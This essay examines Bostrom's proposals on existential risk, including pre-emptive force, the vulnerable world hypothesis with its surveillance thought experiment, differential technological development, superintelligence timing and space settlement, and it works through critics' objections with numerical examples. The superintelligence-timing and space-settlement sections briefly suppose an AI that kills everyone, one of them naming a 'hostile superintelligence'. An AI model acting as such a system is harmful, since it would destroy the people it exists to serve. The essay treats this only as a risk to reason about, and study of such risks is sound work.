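If people cannot wait for an existential disaster and learn from it, they have to act on a forecast. Some of the actions that Bostrom recommended in 2002 would do great harm if the forecast were wrong. His policy section makes five main proposals:

- Scholars should do more research on existential risks, and the public should know enough about them for a useful political debate. He thought a million dollars would make a vast difference to this research but would be a drop in the ocean if spent on world peace.
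- Countries should set up an international framework, not only to share costs but also because one country can undo everyone else's restraint by building a weapon the others have banned.
- Powerful states should stay ready to use force pre-emptively as a last resort.
- Governments and researchers should try to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, a policy he called differential technological development.
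- Governments should pay for programmes against particular risks, such as asteroid surveys, epidemic monitoring and a public watchdog for hazardous physics experiments. Reviews of such experiments often relied on the integrity of researchers who had a personal stake in them.

Research and asteroid surveys are cheap enough to be worthwhile even if the danger is small. The proposals about using force and changing the order in which technologies are developed are more contentious. Space settlement is not on the paper's list of proposals, though people sometimes credit the idea to it.

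### Force as a last resort

Bostrom's case for force starts from the possibility that a treaty could benefit every country and still fail, because each reluctant country can hold out for better terms. He therefore asks what the other countries should do if time is running out.

In Bostrom's scenario, a leading laboratory has just built a general-purpose assembler of the kind Drexler proposed, and nobody yet has a reliable defence against self-copying robots. Designs for the robots may already be on the internet, and other laboratories will soon have assemblers because nearly all the research is public. The technology would then reach hostile states, hate groups and perhaps lone individuals, and eventually one of them would destroy the biosphere.

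Bostrom proposes that countries first agree to limit the use of assemblers and monitor them closely until a defence is ready. Any country that refused would face pressure, then the threat of force, and finally force itself. The attackers should do no more than is necessary to reduce the danger to an acceptable level. They might also owe compensation to the country's people, many of whom would have little or no responsibility for their leaders' actions.

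Bostrom holds that saving humankind overrides the usual moral rule against violating a country's sovereignty. He says that merely deciding to develop a hazardous technology without adequate regulation "must be interpreted as an act of aggression", because it would endanger the rest of the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions.

This goes well beyond the ordinary idea of self-defence, in which a country may claim the right to strike first when it sees an enemy preparing to attack. Bostrom would extend that right to cases where the target plans no attack, but its research might enable someone else to carry one out. If his premises were true, it would be hard to object, since the people of the target country would otherwise die along with everyone else.

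Real governments would not know that the premises were true. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq largely on the claim that it had weapons of mass destruction. United Nations inspectors had found none before the invasion, and the occupying forces found no stockpiles afterwards.

Small errors in estimating the risks could reverse a decision to use force. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival is about to spread a technology that would then have an even chance of causing an existential disaster. Doing nothing carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster. A strike that works six times in ten would reduce this to 2 per cent, but the possibility that it starts a nuclear war would add another 2 points. The total is about 4 per cent, so the strike looks slightly better. If the chance that the rival is about to spread the technology is only 5 per cent, though,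 doing nothing carries a risk of 2.5 per cent and the strike about 3 per cent. No intelligence agency could estimate such figures closely enough to show which option is safer. Maxipok would also give no weight to the people killed in a war that humanity survived.

A government could abuse the argument as well as misjudge it. In 2013 Bostrom warned that people could use speculative talk of risk to rationalize "self-serving aggressive action", oppressive security bureaucracies and restrictions on civil liberties. He thought imperfect institutions could easily increase existential risk on net by trying to act with foresight. That is a good reason to distrust any single state that claims to be saving the world by attacking a rival.

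If one powerful state could bomb laboratories because their research was too dangerous, others could claim the same right, and weaker states would have more reason to hide their research or acquire nuclear weapons as a deterrent. Some historians think that Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor pushed Iraq into a larger, secret weapons programme. In 2023 Yudkowsky applied similar reasoning to AI, writing in Time magazine that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce a halt to advanced AI.

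Torres argues that people who believe an almost limitless future depends on them could use that belief to justify atrocities. Cremer and Kemp's complaint about a small group with unusual values applies especially strongly here, because the people bombed would have had no say in the decision.

A defender of Bostrom can answer Torres in part. The argument for force in the nanotechnology scenario does not depend on counting future generations, since everyone now alive would die. Letting one reckless government gamble with everyone else's lives is also undemocratic. But this answer justifies force only in the scenario Bostrom describes, and it does not help anyone recognize such a case. Requiring independent inspectors to confirm the danger first would reduce error and abuse, but it would also cause delay, which could be fatal in the rare case where Bostrom is right.

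He wanted limits on assemblers only until a defence was ready, but a defence might never come. The emergency controls would then have to be permanent, a possibility he explored next.

### The urn of inventions

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which Bostrom published seventeen years after the original paper, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can draw balls but cannot put them back, and he thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck, not careful policy.

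His main example is an alternative history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Real atomic bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep the easy method secret. But he could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. Even a ban on physics research would have failed eventually, because physicists would have wondered what was so dangerous and some would have worked it out.

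The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing even the most widely condemned acts, the world cannot reliably solve its most serious problems of cooperation, and people's motives are so diverse that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Devastation here means at least 15 per cent of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade, which is far short of an existential disaster. Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

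He describes four kinds of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | An invention has a hidden danger that its makers overlook | "Surprising strangelets" | More caution before first use |
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | "Easy nukes" | Preventive policing |
| 2a | Powerful states gain by using a weapon first | "Safe first strike" | Global governance |
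| 2b | Many people gain a little from actions that are ruinous in combination | "Worse global warming" | Global governance, sometimes with stronger policing |

Reducing the number of people who want to destroy the world would help less than one might expect. Nobody knows how many of them it would take to do ruinous damage with a new weapon, and Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely. If the number needed could be anywhere from one to 100,000, a range of five orders of magnitude, then halving the number of willing destroyers lowers the chance that enough of them remain by only (log₁₀ 2)/5 = 0.30/5, or about 6 percentage points.

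Bostrom concludes that a general solution would need extremely effective policing and strong global governance. To illustrate the policing, he imagines everyone wearing a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software would watch for suspicious actions, and human officers would review the recordings and send police if necessary. He calls this the High-tech Panopticon and estimates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, which is less than 1 per cent of the world's output.

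Such a system would have to find a very small number of people. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, a population of eight billion would include 8,000 such people. If the system wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would flag eight million innocent people, or 1,000 for each person who wanted to destroy a city. Bostrom expects that once several great cities had been destroyed, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter.

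The argument also widens the case for coercing other countries. In 2002 the potential target was a country developing a dangerous technology, but now it could also be a democracy that had merely declined to watch its citizens closely enough. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single state without adequate controls would endanger everyone. Bostrom says such a state would be "a delinquent member of the international community", even if it had refused universal surveillance because it valued privacy and was otherwise well governed. He adds that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would be enough if one dominant superpower could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency.

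Bostrom does not say that governments should build this system. He does not judge whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and he lists serious drawbacks: surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He had already said in a note to the 2013 article that, without adequate safeguards, coordination strong enough to monitor the whole world would create very significant existential risks of its own.

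Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable to cheap mass destruction and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Without such a trend, it is hard to justify permanently restricting liberty to guard against a weapon nobody has described.

Bostrom replies that countries might take too long to build the necessary institutions after a black ball appeared. The superpowers lived in fear of nuclear war for decades, and scrapping most of their weapons would have saved them trillions of dollars, yet they achieved only limited disarmament. This is a good argument for preparing treaties and inspection methods early, but a much weaker one for universal surveillance, which a government could use for other purposes from the start.

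Narrower measures would avoid much of that danger. He suggests, for example, that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. This would not stop every possible black ball, but it would address one that biologists have reason to expect, without requiring anyone to wear a camera.

### Changing the order of inventions

Bostrom's argument for differential technological development starts from the view that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of any feasible technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban is good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, because a little cheating does little harm, but it may be useless against robots that multiply in the wild, because a single breach could end humanity. If each of 200 states had an independent 99.9 per cent chance of enforcing a ban, the chance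 that all of them would succeed would be 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 per cent.

People can still influence how fast technologies develop, and sometimes which comes first. Bostrom wanted defences against self-copying robots in place before many independent powers could build the robots. In biology, he wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective equipment and sensors, and delay biological weapons as long as possible.

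An example shows why the order matters. Suppose a new weapon carries a 2 per cent risk of disaster each year until a defence exists, and the defence would normally arrive ten years later. The total risk is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. If governments delay the weapon by three years and speed up the defence by four, both technologies still arrive, but the gap shrinks to three years and the risk to about 6 per cent.

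The 2019 paper makes the same point about technological determinism, the view that people will invent whatever they can. Even if that is true, the timing of each invention matters. Bostrom advises against research on enriching uranium with lasers, which might make nuclear power slightly cheaper but would remove obstacles to making bombs. He favours tools that detect disease outbreaks or secret weapons programmes. But he concedes that reordering cannot solve the problem if attack is still easier than defence once technology is fully developed.

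In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues refined the idea by distinguishing technologies that make a risky technology safer, those that defend against it, and those that replace it, all of which they thought worth speeding up. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in 2023 for a version he called "d/acc", or defensive acceleration. He wanted faster progress in fields such as biological and computer security, and preferred defences that don't require people to hand control to a central authority. His version avoids much of the danger in Bostrom's surveillance proposal, but vaccines and secure software would not stop every weapon, and the vulnerable world hypothesis is about the weapons that decentralized defences cannot stop.

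One objection is that most technologies help both attackers and defenders. A machine that makes DNA can speed up work on a vaccine or a virus. Bostrom considered developments neutral if they help both equally. He made an exception for those made by "countries we identify as responsible", because they add to "our technological superiority over our potential enemies". Every government considers itself responsible, so two rivals following this advice would both speed up the same dangerous research.

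The Manhattan Project shows how attempts to steer technology can go wrong. Szilard tried to keep the chain reaction secret, failed, and then helped to warn the American government. Many scientists joined the project because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first, but they carried on after Germany's defeat, and the project produced the bomb.

Lack of knowledge is another obstacle, because Bostrom's policy depends on clues about which inventions will be dangerous. The social scientist David Collingridge pointed out in 1980 that a technology is easiest to control early on, when people know least about its effects, and hard to change by the time they understand it. In his 2019 paper, Bostrom modified the urn to allow for clues by giving the balls textures that hint at their colours. Some cases are clear enough to act on. For example, people can tell that disease monitoring is safer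 than research into more lethal viruses without predicting the future of biology.

### Getting superintelligence early

In 2002, Bostrom advised that people should want superintelligence soon, although it appears on his list of hazards. He reasoned that people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that a superintelligence could reduce other risks by advising on policy and speeding up defences against nanotechnology. He thought nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main possible exception was if it was important to reach superintelligence through uploads, which nanotechnology would greatly help people create.

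Suppose superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk whenever it arrives, while nanotechnology carries a 20 per cent risk without a superintelligence's help and a 4 per cent risk with it. The chance of surviving both is then 72 per cent (0.80 × 0.90) if nanotechnology comes first and about 86 per cent (0.90 × 0.96) if superintelligence does.

The weak point is the assumption that superintelligence is equally risky whenever it arrives. If hurrying left less time for safety work and raised the risk from superintelligence to 30 per cent, the chance of survival would be 0.70 × 0.96, or 67 per cent, and nanotechnology should come first. The argument for developing superintelligence early therefore depends on how much waiting would reduce its risk.

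Bostrom (2026) studies that question in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, partly in response to calls for a halt, including Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal for a global ban on advanced AI. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient with a fatal heart condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. He argues that not developing it is also dangerous, since 170,000 people die every day.

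His simplest model counts only the interests of people now alive. They have about 40 more years to live on average. If a successful superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, would raise life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the promised medicine. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent.

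Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety improves. A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to about 2.5 per cent of people dying each year. If the risk from launching is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, it would be 18 per cent after one year, but 2.5 per cent of people would have died waiting. The chance that someone alive today benefits would go from 80 per cent to 0.975 × 82 per cent, or just under 80 per cent, so waiting gains nothing. If the risk halved each year instead, it would be worth waiting two or three years. Very slow progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves so little, unless the initial risk is so high that launching is never worthwhile.

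Under many assumptions, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to highly capable AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He adds that badly organized pauses could do more harm than good. For example, if only the most careful developers paused, the least careful could take the lead.

Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival would get a very different answer from the same figures. Bostrom's notes cite a 2021 model by Binder in which people should wait until another year's delay would add as much risk from other dangers as it would remove from launching. If other existential risks total 0.1 per cent a year, and the risk from launching starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is after about 28 years, when the launch risk is about 1 per cent. About half the people now alive would have died by then. Maxipok and concern for the living can therefore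 conflict sharply, although Bostrom has defended both as worth considering.

Bostrom did not claim to have settled the matter. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he had also planned to analyse which timing would minimize existential risk, but left this out because the text was already long. One reader commenting on the paper predicted that people would quote its calculation as general support for acceleration. Someone replied in the same discussion that the focus on people now alive was one component of a more plausible view, not the correct view by itself.

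Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65. He is one of the living people whose interests the model includes, so those interests do not all favor acceleration. But "accelerationism" is too simple a label for a paper that recommends waiting several years in some cases and never launching in others. The fairer criticism is that the paper leaves out future generations, which in 2013 were Bostrom's main reason for caring about existential risk.

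### Space settlement

Bostrom does not recommend settling space in either the journal text or his own copy of the 2002 paper. He imagines that a successful humanity might spread between galaxies, but warns that a race to colonize could waste shared resources.

The idea that space settlements protect humanity appears in Bostrom's 2013 article, as one of several reasons why a civilization that has reached technological maturity would probably be safe. Once there were many self-sustaining colonies, a disaster confined to one planet could not kill everyone. Bostrom is predicting what happens after the dangerous period, not advising on how to get through it. Humanity must eventually leave the Earth to survive, but a century's delay would use up only a ten-millionth of the roughly billion years available.

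Others have proposed settling space now. On the blog Slate Star Codex, *Should we colonize space to mitigate x-risk?* (Nick D. and Rob S., 2019) considers sealed, self-sufficient habitats, either colonies in space or "lifeboats" on Earth, where a few thousand people might survive if every effort to prevent a catastrophe failed. Colonies would protect better against asteroids, but lifeboats would be cheaper, easier to build and less likely to break down, and would protect about as well against most other dangers. The weakness of lifeboats is that governments could easily stop paying for them. A distant colony would be harder to close, but one that still relied on supplies from Earth would fail if Earth did.

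A space colony protects humanity only against dangers that do not reach it. Suppose that in a given century the Earth and a colony each face an independent 5 per cent risk of destruction, and both share a further 5 per cent risk from something that would kill everyone anywhere, such as a hostile superintelligence. With the Earth alone, the risk of extinction is 1 − 0.95², or about 9.8 per cent. With the colony, it is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05², or about 5.2 per cent. The first colony nearly halves the risk, but further colonies would barely reduce it, because the shared risk would remain.

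That calculation assumes settlement creates no new dangers. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that large-scale expansion into space would make catastrophe more likely, partly because the technologies involved have military uses. The ability to push an asteroid away from the Earth, for example, could also help someone aim one at it. Independent colonies might become rivals of the Earth and of one another, with weapons far more destructive than today's. If settlement added a 5 per cent chance of a war that killed everyone on both worlds, the total risk in the example would rise to about 10 per cent, slightly more than if nobody had left.

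Looking further ahead, Torres argues that populations on distant worlds could diverge until they no longer understood or trusted one another. No government could rule them all, because messages and fleets cannot travel faster than light. Each population might think it safest to strike first, so relations between worlds would resemble Thomas Hobbes's account of life without a state. Torres also worries about how much suffering this future might contain. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, likewise asks whether the expected value of the future is positive before weighing the benefits and risks of settlement, since colonies would multiply whatever the future held.

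Distance also weakens the case for war, because a neighbour several light-years away would gain little from conquest and need a very long time to attempt it. Defenders of settlement worry that exaggerated fears could delay or prevent a flourishing future in space. Torres's argument depends on attack being easier than defence across these distances, and nobody knows whether it is. Deudney's concern is more immediate, because rockets and some form of asteroid deflection already exist, and the governments that control them are rivals.

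Shelters on Earth give much of the same protection without those dangers. If countries do settle other planets, they would do better to agree on rules for weapons and inspections beforehand, while every launch site is still on Earth and no colony is strong enough to refuse.
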